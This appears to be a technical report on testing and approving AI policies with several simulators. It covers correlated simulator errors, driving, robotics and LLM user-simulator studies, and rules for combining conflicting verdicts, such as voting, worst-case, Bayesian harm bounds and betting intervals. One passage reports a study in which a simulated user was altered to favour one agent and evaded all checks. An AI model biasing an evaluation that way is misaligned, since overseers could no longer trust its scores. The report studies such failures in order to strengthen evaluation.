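With 24 models and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent models is about 7. With a correlation of 0.3 it is about 3, and adding more models cannot raise it above 3.3. The formula concerns average errors, so it doesn't directly give the chance that every model misses the same hazard.

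Simulators for AI policies also have components in common:

| Shared component | Example | Errors that could recur |
|---|---|---|
| Game engine | CARLA, for driving, and AirSim, for drones and cars, both use Unreal Engine | Unrealistic light, rain or reflections |
| Physics library | The robot simulators robosuite and DeepMind Control Suite both use MuJoCo | Wrong friction or contact forces |
| Driving data | The traffic simulators Waymax and Nocturne both use Waymo's recordings | Behaviour that is rare or absent in the recorded areas |
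| Patient equations | UVA/Padova and its open-source Python version | Missing effects of exercise |
| Language model | Agent tests in which the same model plays the user or judges the results | The same mannerisms and mistaken judgments |

Pretrained world models could add to the overlap. If two companies adapt the same model, such as one from Nvidia's Cosmos family, both start with any errors it learned, even if they share no code. Using a common supplier has a similar effect, as when most insurers use catastrophe models from the same few firms.

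How much a shared component matters depends on the policy. An unrealistic reflection could cause a policy that drives from camera images to make mistakes, but it doesn't affect one that receives other cars' positions as numbers. A list of shared components shows where to look for shared errors, but not how many there are.

Research on redundancy can also miss this kind of overlap. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024) had three object detectors vote on what a simulated car was seeing. The vote could tolerate damage to one detector. But the detectors were three sizes of the same design, YOLOv5, and the researchers created the faults by randomly changing their internal numbers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often three undamaged detectors would miss the same pedestrian.

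### Measuring independence

Some regulators have used checklists instead of measurements. According to the National Academies, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed in its 1996 guidelines that two digital systems were diverse enough if they differed in programming language, hardware, function, input signal and design, including the design team. Differences in function and input signal are probably the most valuable of these. In the experiments with AI-written programs, changing the programming language achieved little.

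A more direct test uses the list of known hazards suggested earlier, marked to show which simulators miss each one. If one simulator misses F₁ of T hazards and another misses F₂, they should both miss about F₁F₂/T by chance. With 200 hazards and 12 misses per simulator, chance would produce 0.7 joint misses on average. Five joint misses would be more than five standard deviations above that, and would match the overlap in the earlier example with easy and hard hazards. With several simulators, the share that misses a hazard also gives a rough estimate of its θ.

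The choice of hazards can bias the result. Developers will already have corrected their simulators for famous accidents, so testing on those would make it look rare for both simulators to miss the same hazard. Knight and Leveson suggest that shared faults may also be more likely to survive ordinary testing, because they reflect misconceptions common among programmers. Accidents that happened after both simulators were finished would be a fairer test, though there may not be many.

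Measurement can't support very strong claims either. To show with 99% confidence that a simulator misses at most 1 hazard in 100, a regulator would have to test it on about 460 hazards without a miss. If two simulators each passed that test and were known to be independent, the regulator could multiply the two limits and conclude that both miss the same hazard at most 1 time in 10,000. Without knowing they were independent, the regulator would have to test them on about 46,000 hazards without both missing the same one.

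### The cost of forced diversity

A second simulator doesn't necessarily double the cost. Littlewood and colleagues explain that each team has to repeat the coding, but they need only one specification, and testing the versions against each other can make checking cheaper. But the specification needs more care, and coordinating several teams takes time. In one experiment they describe, a second version masked about 70% of the failures of the first. That may be good value even at twice the price, because a single version gets harder to improve as its remaining faults become rarer.

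AI has made simulator code much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that N versions used to cost around N times as much as one, and that language models have led people to experiment with the idea again. But a simulator also needs data. If ten AI-written diabetes simulators all use the UVA/Padova tracer measurements, they will share any errors in them. Spending money on a second set of measurements may therefore add more independence than spending it on another program.

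Keeping teams apart also creates a safety risk. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 aircraft because diversity would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Simulator developers would face a similar choice. If one team discovers that real patients have low glucose more often than its virtual patients do, telling the other team makes both simulators more accurate but also more alike. Withholding a known safety problem to preserve diversity would be hard to defend, so it makes more sense for the teams to share what they learn about hazards while using different data and modelling methods.

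## Testing one policy in several simulators

A tester can find out how much two simulators' errors overlap by running the same policy through the same scenarios in both. Most studies of this kind are about driving. They show that verdicts often change with the simulator, but few include a real vehicle, so they rarely show which simulator was right.

### One pedestrian in two industrial simulators

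In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They kept the scene as simple as they could, with one car on a straight road, one pedestrian crossing from the right, and no buildings or shadows. Only the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed varied. A search algorithm looked for dangerous combinations separately in each simulator, producing 400 scenarios per simulator. A scenario counted as unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had failed to detect them.

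The totals were almost identical, with 229 unsafe scenarios in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. But when the researchers replayed the 229 in Pro-SiVIC, only 78 (34%) were unsafe there. In the other direction, 212 of the 236 (90%) were also unsafe in PreScan. Adding up both sets of replays gives the verdicts on all 800 scenarios:

| | Unsafe in Pro-SiVIC | Safe in Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in PreScan | 290 | 151 |
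| Safe in PreScan | 62 | 297 |

Some disagreement is expected, because the worst results from a search are partly due to the simulator's errors, just as the highest policy scores are. But this is true of failures found in either simulator, so it doesn't explain why those found in PreScan were so much harder to reproduce.

In 106 of the 151 scenarios that were unsafe only in PreScan, the car and the pedestrian moved differently in Pro-SiVIC and never came dangerously close. In the other 45, they came dangerously close, but the system detected the pedestrian.

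A developer would also have looked for different faults depending on the simulator. Unsafe scenarios in PreScan mostly involved a fast car, while those in Pro-SiVIC mostly depended on the pedestrian's direction. The only pattern the simulators shared was that every scenario with the car above 72 km/h was unsafe. Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators, but without tests on a real car they couldn't tell whether PreScan was raising false alarms or Pro-SiVIC was missing real dangers.

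### When one simulator disagrees with itself

Pro-SiVIC lost about a fifth of the messages it sent to the warning system, so the researchers ran each scenario there 20 times and used the most common result. Other testers need similar precautions, because a simulator can give different results for the same scenario from one run to the next. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) shows two runs of one test in the CARLA simulator. The car avoids a bicycle in one run and hits it in the other.

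Researchers ran 4,100 random tests ten times each and counted how often the verdict changed. The tests covered up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a distance from other vehicles.

| Simulator and driving system | Tests with changing verdicts, by requirement |
|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, with traffic | 23–74% |
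| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty road | 1% (lane-keeping only) |

The two BeamNG rows use the same simulator and the same driver, so instability depends heavily on the scenario. Two researchers watched videos of 40 unstable tests and found physically impossible events in only one, where the streets vanished. In the rest, the car behaved erratically or the runs differed in ordinary ways, so a tester can't discard unstable runs as glitches.

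These percentages overstate how often two single runs would disagree. A test that fails 10% of the time has a 65% chance of producing at least one pass and one failure in ten runs, but two runs disagree only 18% of the time. Even so, a tester who runs each scenario once in two simulators will mistake some random variation for a difference between them.

According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a study by Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA are potentially unstable. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists image rendering, physics calculations and processes running at the same time as possible causes. Fixing the random seed may therefore not be enough to remove the instability.

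### Digital siblings

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested neural networks that keep a car in its lane, using two simulators to predict failures in a third. The first two, the "digital siblings", were general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and one from the education company Udacity. The third was a digital twin, a simulator built to copy a particular vehicle, in this case a 1:16-scale electric model car called a Donkey Car.

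The method begins with a separate test campaign in each sibling. A search generates roads likely to make the car leave its lane and sorts them on a grid by number of turns and sharpest curve. Each cell of the grid records the share of its roads on which the car failed. The researchers then migrate the tests by running each sibling's roads in the other, so that both grids cover the same roads. Finally, they merge the grids by multiplying the two failure rates in each cell. If the car fails on 80% of a cell's roads in one sibling and 50% in the other, the merged rate is 40%, and if it never fails in one of them, the merged rate is zero.

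To check the predictions, the researchers ran all the roads in the digital twin. They tested three networks, each on raw simulated images and on images altered to look like photographs, for a total of six cases. In four of the six, the merged failure rates correlated better with the twin's than either sibling's did. In one of these four, the correlation was 0.71 for the merged rates, 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. In another case, the merged rates correlated less well than either sibling's, at 0.45 against 0.47 and 0.52.

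Biagiola and colleagues also tried predicting the twin's failures from how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. On this measure, BeamNG alone correlated better with the twin than the pair did in all six cases. A tester who knew that in advance wouldn't have needed Udacity. Using both simulators mainly protects testers who don't know which is better and might otherwise pick Udacity alone and do worse.

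Multiplying the failure rates also removes any failure that only one sibling reveals. The researchers chose this rule to make the best use of scarce field tests, but it would suit a regulator less well. No one drove the model car on these roads, so the evidence for the twin comes from an earlier study, in which three networks steered much the same way in the twin as in the real car.

### MultiSim

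With separate campaigns, each search can spend hours on roads that cause failures only in its own simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes MultiSim, a method that instead runs both simulators during a single search. It looks for simulator-agnostic failures, which are policy failures that appear in every simulator that runs the same scenario.

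MultiSim describes a road by ten numbers, the lengths and angles of its five segments. It starts with 20 random roads, has the policy drive each one in both simulators, and gives each road four scores:

F(x) = (f₁, f₂, f_d, f_a)

Here f₁ and f₂ are based on how far the car strays from the centre of the lane in each simulator, and the search looks for roads where the car strays far in both. It also tries to keep f_d, the distance between f₁ and f₂, small so that the simulators agree, and f_a, the distance from roads already found, large so that it doesn't keep returning the same road.

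The search favours a road if no other road is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. It makes new roads by swapping the ends of two existing ones and by changing segments slightly, and it replaces some of the weaker roads with random ones. It runs for up to six hours. A road counts as a failure if the car strays more than 2.2 metres in both simulators.

The researchers then checked a sample of the failures in a third simulator that the search had not used. They ran each road five times and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time.

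The MultiSim study tested three driving systems. DAVE-2 is a convolutional network that steers from camera images, ViT does the same with a transformer, and TCP also receives planned waypoints. The simulators were BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey Car, used in all three pairs. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator.

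Part of the lead over a single simulator follows from how the study defines a valid failure. Suppose the car fails on 100 roads in one simulator, on 60 of those in a second, and on 45 of those 60 in a third, which is used for validation. If the search used only the first simulator, 45% of the failures it found would be valid. Adding the second would raise that share to 75%, even though both searches found the same 45 valid failures. The comparison with digital siblings is fairer, because both methods use two simulators to find failures and a third to validate them. MultiSim's lead in that comparison was only five percentage points, although it found up to 3.4 times as many valid failures.

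The results also depended on which simulators were paired. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only about 25% for TCP, the lowest of the three pairs. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% were valid for TCP but 55% for DAVE-2, which was less than with BeamNG alone. Searches for DAVE-2 were also slower with two simulators, taking 35% to 56% of the time budget to find the first valid failure, compared with 22% to 26% with one. Searches for TCP were faster with two simulators, taking 31% to 41% of the budget, compared with 59% to 80% with one.

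The 99% figure needs particular caution because those failures were validated in Udacity. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car steers less well in Udacity than in the other two simulators, and suggest this may be why Udacity seemed so reliable as a validator. Almost any failure will recur in a simulator where the car leaves its lane easily, and if the car failed on every road, the valid share would be 100%. Udacity and Donkey also both use the Unity game engine, so they may share some errors.

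### High agreement and rare failures

Two simulators can agree most of the time just because most scenarios are easy. If a policy fails 10% of scenarios in each simulator, and the failures are independent, the simulators will still agree on 82% of scenarios.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared fast, simplified simulators with slower, more detailed ones. Their verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for the driving system Autoware Mini and 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. But only 1.7% of all scenarios produced a failure in both simulators. When the verdicts differed, the simplified simulator had usually missed a failure.

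In one set of cut-in tests, searches in the simplified simulator ran about 600 scenarios each and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator ran about half as many scenarios and found 129 failures on average. The simplified simulator gave the driving system the exact positions of other vehicles, while in the detailed one it had to work them out from laser scans.

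SimFusion learns from past runs which scenarios are likely to get the same verdict in the simplified and detailed simulators. It runs those in the simplified one and the rest in the detailed one. In the same amount of time, it found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searches in the detailed simulator alone. But it also missed some failures. In a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simplified simulator, 20% of those for emergency braking and 16% of those for FrenetiX failed when rerun in the detailed one.

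### Robot policies in simulators and on real robots

All these driving studies judge correctness by agreement with a simulator, whether a third general-purpose one, a digital twin or the more detailed of two. Simulators that share an error can produce the same wrong result. Robotics offers better evidence, because researchers can repeat a task with a real robot arm many times at little risk.

Researchers usually report the correlation between simulated and real scores. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation, which reflects how large a simulator's ranking errors are in terms of real scores. For each policy, the measure takes the largest difference in real score between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences across all policies. If three policies have real success rates of 90%, 60%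 and 50% and the simulator swaps the last two, the differences are 0, 10 and 10 points, and the average is 6.7.

*BWM* (2026) shows how much the choice of simulator can matter. It scored five robot policies in six world models and compared the results with those from RoboTwin, a conventional simulator. The correlations ranged from 0.483, for a model from Nvidia's Cosmos family, to 0.986. With only five policies, even a correlation of 0.86 would arise by chance more than one time in twenty. The reference was also, again, a simulator rather than real robots.

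Some comparisons with real robots are encouraging. *RoboWorld* (2026) scored eight policies in a world model and found a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard based on real robots. *PolaRiS* (2025) also reports strong correlations, based on six simulated environments, each paired with a real one in which every policy ran 20 times. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated and real scores were strongly correlated on four tasks, although policies scored slightly higher in simulation. But the starting positions in that study came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data, which probably made accurate prediction easier.

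Other results are less reassuring. *AutoEval* (2025) found that errors in simulation affected some policies more than others, so their simulated rankings differed from those on real robots. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulator against reality with three policies on a single task, putting a carrot on a plate.

*MANIGUARD* (2026) offers the most relevant comparison for safety. It ran three policies in four matched settings, 30 times each in simulation and 30 times each on a real robot arm. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for success without a safety violation, but only 0.09 for the rate of violations. The same kinds of accident happened in both, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer, but not equally often. Chance may explain part of the low correlation, since 30 runs measure a true violation rate of 10% with a standard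 error of about 5.5 percentage points. Even so, a regulator with a limit on violations could not have relied on the simulated rate.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) compared individual runs under matched conditions. The correlation was 0.974 between two simulators, but between a simulator and a real robot it was 0.702 in one experiment, 0.588 in a second and −0.051 in a third. In the second experiment, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.820 in simulation and 0.825 in reality, so the simulator predicted the average well but was often wrong about individual runs. The third correlation is not very informative, because the real robot almost always succeeded and there was little variation to predict.

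A tester can use matched runs to correct a simulator's results by adding the average gap between real and simulated scores to the average of a larger number of simulated runs. In the first experiment, 700 extra simulated runs averaged 0.174 and the gap was 0.058, so the corrected score was 0.232. Its precision depends mainly on how much the gap varies from run to run. Based on the variation between the real robot and the simulator in the first experiment, this method would need about half as many reference runs as testing without a simulator. The variation between the two simulators gives an estimate of only about a twentieth as many, so a tester who had only compared simulators with each other would have planned far too few real runs.

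### Language-model agents and simulated users

For an agent that serves customers, changing the language model that plays the customer amounts to changing the simulator. *UserProxyBench* (2026) varied the customer model while keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, so whether it passed a threshold of 0.7 would depend on which model played the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that the success rate of an older agent, GPT-4o, differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user.

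An agent can score the same with two simulated users of different quality. In UserProxyBench's telecom tasks, the agent earned a reward of 0.947 with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini as the user, but the benchmark's quality scores for those users were 0.474 and 0.737, respectively. In another successful run, the simulated user said it was turning off airplane mode but never did. The most common fault, giving away information too early, lowered the agent's pass rate by only 4 points on average. Straying from the user's goal lowered it by 52 points but was much rarer. Comparing the agent's scores would therefore expose some bad simulated users but miss many others.

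A simulated user can also favour one agent over another. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered a simulated user to give a chosen agent more favourable feedback, which changed the agents' scores and rankings. None of the three sets of checks it examined detected the alteration. Testing with several simulated users could reveal this kind of bias, unless they all favour the same agent.

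Comparisons with people suggest that simulated users share biases. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong, and many rated the agent more favourably. An agent that can't cope with a vague or annoyed customer could therefore do well with all 31, and adding more simulated users of the same kind would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

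## Deciding on approval when simulators disagree

A regulator has to approve or reject a policy even when simulators disagree about it, whereas a researcher can simply report the disagreement. The regulator therefore needs a rule for turning conflicting results into one decision. It could approve only if the policy passes in every simulator, follow the majority, average the scores, use the worst score, give more weight to simulators with a good record, or order a real-world test.

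Suppose three simulators with independent errors test every policy, and each flags a dangerous policy with probability 0.8 and a safe one with probability 0.1. If a policy must pass all three, a dangerous one is approved only when every simulator fails to flag it, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But one false alarm is enough to reject a safe policy, so this rule rejects 27.1% of safe policies (1 − 0.9³). A majority vote approves 10.4% of dangerous policies and rejects only 2.8% of safe ones.

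| Rule | False approvals | False rejections | False approvals with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator only | 20% | 10% | 24% |
| Approve if all three pass | 0.8% | 27.1% | 5.8% |
| Majority vote | 10.4% | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Average score, same limit | 7.2% | 1.3% | 11.9% |
| Average score, stricter limit | 0.8% | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Reject only if all three flag | 48.8% | 0.1% | 51.4% |
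| Real-world test if verdicts differ | 0.8% | 0.1% | 5.8% |

The last column assumes that 5% of dangerous policies fall into a blind spot shared by all three simulators and get a clean result from each. The bottom row assumes that the real-world test is always right.

### Votes, averages and worst cases

The choice between requiring three passes and taking a majority depends on how harmful each kind of error is and what share of submitted policies are dangerous. If 20% are dangerous, requiring three passes does less harm when a false approval is more than about ten times as bad as a false rejection. If only 2% are dangerous, a false approval has to be more than about 120 times as bad. A regulator of insulin pumps might well consider false approvals that much worse, but a company choosing a policy for sorting parcels probably wouldn't.

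Averaging requires simulators to give scores instead of verdicts. The table's figures are based on simulators that each give a danger score with normally distributed errors and flag any policy above a limit. With the same limit, averaging makes fewer errors of both kinds than a majority vote, because a vote doesn't reflect whether a policy passed easily or narrowly. With a stricter limit, averaging has the same 0.8% false approval rate as the three-pass rule but rejects only 10.2% of safe policies instead of 27.1%.

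That advantage disappears if one simulator includes a hazard that the others leave out. Suppose the limit is 1 crash per 1,000 cut-ins and only one of three simulators includes rain. If the policy crashes 2.5 times per 1,000 cut-ins in that simulator and never in the other two, the average is 0.83 and the policy passes. A worst-case rule, which compares the highest crash rate with the limit, would reject it. The worst-case rule therefore handles omissions better than averaging does, though it handles random errors less well. When every simulator has the same limit, the rule is equivalent to requiring the policy to pass in all three. The US Federal Reserve also applies a worst-case rule in its bank stress tests, where it uses the worse of two market shocks.

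Weighting by accuracy makes no difference in this example, because all three simulators are equally good. Suppose instead that one of them flags 95% of dangerous policies and only 1% of safe ones. A majority vote would then produce 5.6% false approvals and 1.2% false rejections, slightly worse than that simulator alone, because the two weaker simulators can outvote it. Giving it more weight solves this, but the regulator needs real-world results to know which simulator is best. Most of those results come from ordinary conditions, so a driving simulator that doesn't model ice could build up an excellent record over a summer.

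### A blind spot common to all the simulators

With a 5% common blind spot, any rule that approves every policy with three clean results has a false approval rate of at least 5%. Requiring three passes still helps, but 87% of the remaining false approvals come from the blind spot. Going from three simulators to ten, all with the same blind spot, would reduce false approvals only from 5.8% to 5.0% and raise false rejections from 27% to 65%.

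The shared blind spot also weakens the evidence from a unanimous pass. If 20% of submissions are dangerous, a policy that passes all three simulators has a 0.3% chance of being dangerous without the blind spot and a 1.9% chance with it. The regulator couldn't tell from the simulators' verdicts which figure applies. Since separate teams tend to miss the same difficult hazards, assuming there is no blind spot would be optimistic.

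### Why a debugging rule is too lax for approval

MultiSim searches for simulator-agnostic failures, and Sorokin and colleagues treat the rest as invalid, assuming they come from a problem with the simulator. This is a sensible way to look for bugs, because investigating false alarms wastes engineers' time. Teams usually have more real failures than they can fix at once, so missing one does little harm as long as the search finds others.

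If the same rule were used for approval, it would reject a policy only if all three simulators flagged it. In the example, it would approve 48.8% of dangerous policies, more than twice as many as a single simulator would. Adding simulators would raise that share further, to 67% with five, because the rule approves a dangerous policy if even one simulator misses the danger.

A regulator should treat a failure in one simulator out of three as a reason to look further. Sorokin and colleagues also suggest using an odd number of simulators to reach a consensus. A majority vote is much safer than rejecting a policy only if it fails in every simulator, but it still discards the warning when only one simulator includes the hazard.

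### Referring disputed policies to a real-world test

A regulator can approve a policy that all three simulators pass, reject one that all three flag, and order a real-world test for the rest. In the example, 48% of dangerous policies and 27% of safe ones would need the test. If 20% of submissions are dangerous, 31% of all submissions would need it.

This works only if the test is accurate. If it catches 90% of dangerous policies and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones, false approvals rise from 0.8% to 5.6% and false rejections from 0.1% to about 1.5%. Both rates are still lower than with a majority vote.

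The regulator can run fewer tests by considering how many simulators flag a policy. A policy flagged by two simulators has a 78% chance of being dangerous, compared with 9% for a policy flagged by one. If the regulator rejected policies flagged by two simulators outright and tested only those flagged by one, the share of submissions that need a test would fall from 31% to 21%. With a perfect test, false approvals would stay at 0.8%, while false rejections would rise to 2.8%.

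*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, also recommends targeted real-world checks for uncertain cases. But these checks can't reveal a blind spot that all the simulators share, because the policies it affects pass in every simulator and so don't look uncertain. The regulator would also have to test some of the policies that passed everywhere. In the blind-spot example, testing a random fifth of them would reduce false approvals from 5.8% to 4.6%, if the test always revealed the danger.

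### The worst theory that is still plausible

Under a strict worst-case rule, one badly built simulator can block any policy. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a version that takes the evidence for each theory into account. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world that fit the data equally well. One theory is true, but nobody knows which. If the member with the true theory is in the minority, a majority vote can approve a harmful action. But the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is always at least as high as the true probability.

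Real theories don't all fit the data equally well, so each gets a posterior weight, which is proportional to its initial weight times the probability it gave to the observed data. The rule ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is then:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm predicted by any theory the rule keeps

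Bengio and colleagues prove that this holds at every point in time with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true theory. The observations don't have to be independent. A simpler version for independent observations multiplies each theory's weight by the harm it predicts and uses the theory with the highest product. It gives a valid bound once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much.

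The paper applies the rule to individual actions while an agent is running, but a regulator could use it to combine simulators. Suppose three simulators start with equal weights and the regulator wants 95% confidence. Then α has to be below 0.05/3, or about 1.7%. After some real observations, the simulators have these weights and predictions for a new policy:

| Simulator | Weight | Predicted probability of harm |
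|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 0.2% |
| C | 2% | 5% |

The weighted average is 0.2%, so a regulator with a limit of 1% would approve the policy. The cautious rule rejects the policy because it keeps simulator C, whose 2% weight is above the cutoff. If further evidence reduced C's weight to 1%, the rule would drop it and the bound would fall to 0.2%.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates and to have some initial weight. That is a lot to assume of three simulators that all simplify the world. If they all omit black ice, none of them is the true theory, and the highest prediction may be too low. The paper notes that in such cases the weight concentrates on the theories closest to the truth if the data are independent. But the theory that best fits ordinary data may still leave out a rare hazard.

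The rule can also block nearly every action. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, and an explosion ends the game if the reward exceeds a threshold. With a low α, the rule rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a high α, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The researchers list excessive caution as an open problem, since a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

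Adding simulators makes this worse. With 1,000 equally weighted simulators, α would have to be below 0.005%, so the regulator would need much more evidence before it could ignore an implausible one. The regulator also has to set the limit per action based on the total risk over the whole run. In the game, a limit of 10% per action would allow up to a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 actions, even if the predictions were perfect.

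### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Matched real trials can correct one simulator's average score, and they can also reconcile the scores of two simulators that disagree. Suppose one simulator puts a robot's failure rate at 2% and another puts it at 12%. In 100 matched real trials, the robot fails 3 percentage points more often than in the first simulator and 7 points less often than in the second. Adding 3 points to the first rate and subtracting 7 from the second gives 5% in both cases, so the regulator doesn't have to decide which simulator is right.

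Statisticians call this correction prediction-powered inference. It saves real trials only if the simulator can predict which runs will go well. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a related method that also scales the simulated results to fit the real ones as well as possible. With n matched runs, k extra simulated runs, a standard deviation σ in the real results and a correlation ρ between real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate is:

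(σ² / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

With no simulator, the variance would be σ²/n. If k is very large, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the variance by about half, and 0.9 reduces it by about four fifths. If the correlation is zero, simulated runs don't reduce the variance, however many there are. Luo and colleagues also train a model to predict real results from simulated ones and features of the scenario. This can raise the correlation, but the real runs used for training can't be reused in the estimate.

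*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* measured this saving in robot experiments. Researchers tested a policy on 60 real objects, recreated them in simulation and added 700 simulated ones. The simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. By the paper's measure of trials saved, matching that without the simulator would have taken over 25% more effort on the real robot. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%. When the correlation was close to zero, there was no saving. Extra simulations stopped helping after about 5,000, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real trials.

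Some methods produce intervals that are too narrow. The same study treated one simulator as reality to check whether the intervals contained the right answer. Intervals from a standard version of the scaling method sometimes missed it more often as the number of simulated runs grew. A regulator should therefore prefer a method with a guarantee for small samples, even if its intervals are wider.

Correcting simulator results with real trials is also much better for estimating average performance than for finding rare disasters. After 60 real trials without an accident, the true accident rate could still be nearly 5%. Luo and colleagues stress that testers must check rare extremes and known types of failure separately. *X4Val* (2026), which can learn from unmatched simulated and real data, also estimates only averages, and its final estimate must use scenarios drawn from the conditions in which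 the policy will operate.

This conflicts with the referral rule, because the simple correction requires a random sample of real trials. If the regulator runs real trials only in scenarios where simulators disagree, the average gap in those trials will probably be larger than it would be elsewhere. The regulator should either report those trials separately or weight them by how likely each scenario was to be chosen.

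### Betting on real results

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026), from Iowa State University, describes a method that uses real trials to weight the simulators and gives a valid confidence interval for the real failure rate even if all of them are bad. For each possible value of the failure rate, the method starts with one unit of imaginary money and makes a series of bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the bets break even on average, and the chance that the money ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%. The method discards every value for which the money grows that much, and the remaining values form the 95% confidence interval.

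The simulators only determine the size and direction of the bets. Suppose the value under test is a failure rate of 20%, and the simulators together predict 10%. The formula gives a bet that multiplies the money by 1.2 after each success and by 0.2 after each failure. If the robot succeeds every time, 17 trials are enough to rule out a 20% failure rate. If the simulators together predicted 14% instead, the bets would be smaller and ruling out 20% would take more than 30 trials. After each real trial, simulators that predicted the result well gain weight in the next bet.

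Inaccurate simulators therefore make the interval wider but no less reliable. As Chen and Weng (2026) show in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, the proof holds for any bet placed before the result is known. The tester can also look at the interval after every trial and stop at any point, which would invalidate many ordinary confidence intervals. The trials still have to be independent and representative of real use.

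In experiments that included three robots, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those from other methods. They were 32% narrower with at most 30 real trials, and only 10% narrower with at most 10. Most of the "simulators" in these experiments were simple probability distributions that did not model the robot. In a test of a humanoid robot, three variants of a physics simulator did about as well as much larger sets of these distributions.

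*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) describes an earlier version that gives a single estimate without an interval but provides a useful check on the simulators. If betting on their predictions of whether each real result will be above or below the running estimate multiplies the starting money by 20, that is strong evidence that they contain real information. A simulator can pass this check even if its failure rate is wrong.

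### How Florida combines hurricane models

Insurers and public funds already have to make decisions from conflicting simulators. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses and charges them a premium based on simulated storms. According to Paragon Strategic Solutions' *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026), the formula for 2026 combines six models that a state commission has found acceptable. Paragon ranks them by the annual loss they predict for the fund and gives them these weights:

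| Rank, from lowest to highest predicted loss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5% | 15% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 5% |

When the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund used five models, the weights were 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5%. Paragon presented the new formula in April 2026, and the fund's *2026 Proposed Rates* (2026) lists the trustees' vote for June.

These weights limit the influence of an outlier. Suppose the six models predict losses of $0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 2.5 billion. The weighted result is $1.12 billion, compared with $1.23 billion for a simple average and $2.5 billion for the worst case. If the highest prediction doubled to $5 billion, the simple average would rise by $417 million and the weighted result by $125 million.

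The weights depend on rank, so a good record doesn't increase a model's weight. Paragon uses a different rule to divide the premium between areas and types of building, giving four of the models equal weight. The Florida Senate's *SB 1448* (2026), as filed, would require the hurricane part of the formula to average the results of all accepted models.

A committee of Texas's windstorm insurer has recommended a similar rule, according to Insurance Journal's *TWIA Committee Recommends Method for Determining PML for 2026 Storm Season* (2025). The rule gives the highest and lowest of four model estimates a weight of 20% each and the middle two 30% each. The insurer uses the weighted average to estimate a level that its losses should exceed in no more than one storm season in 50.

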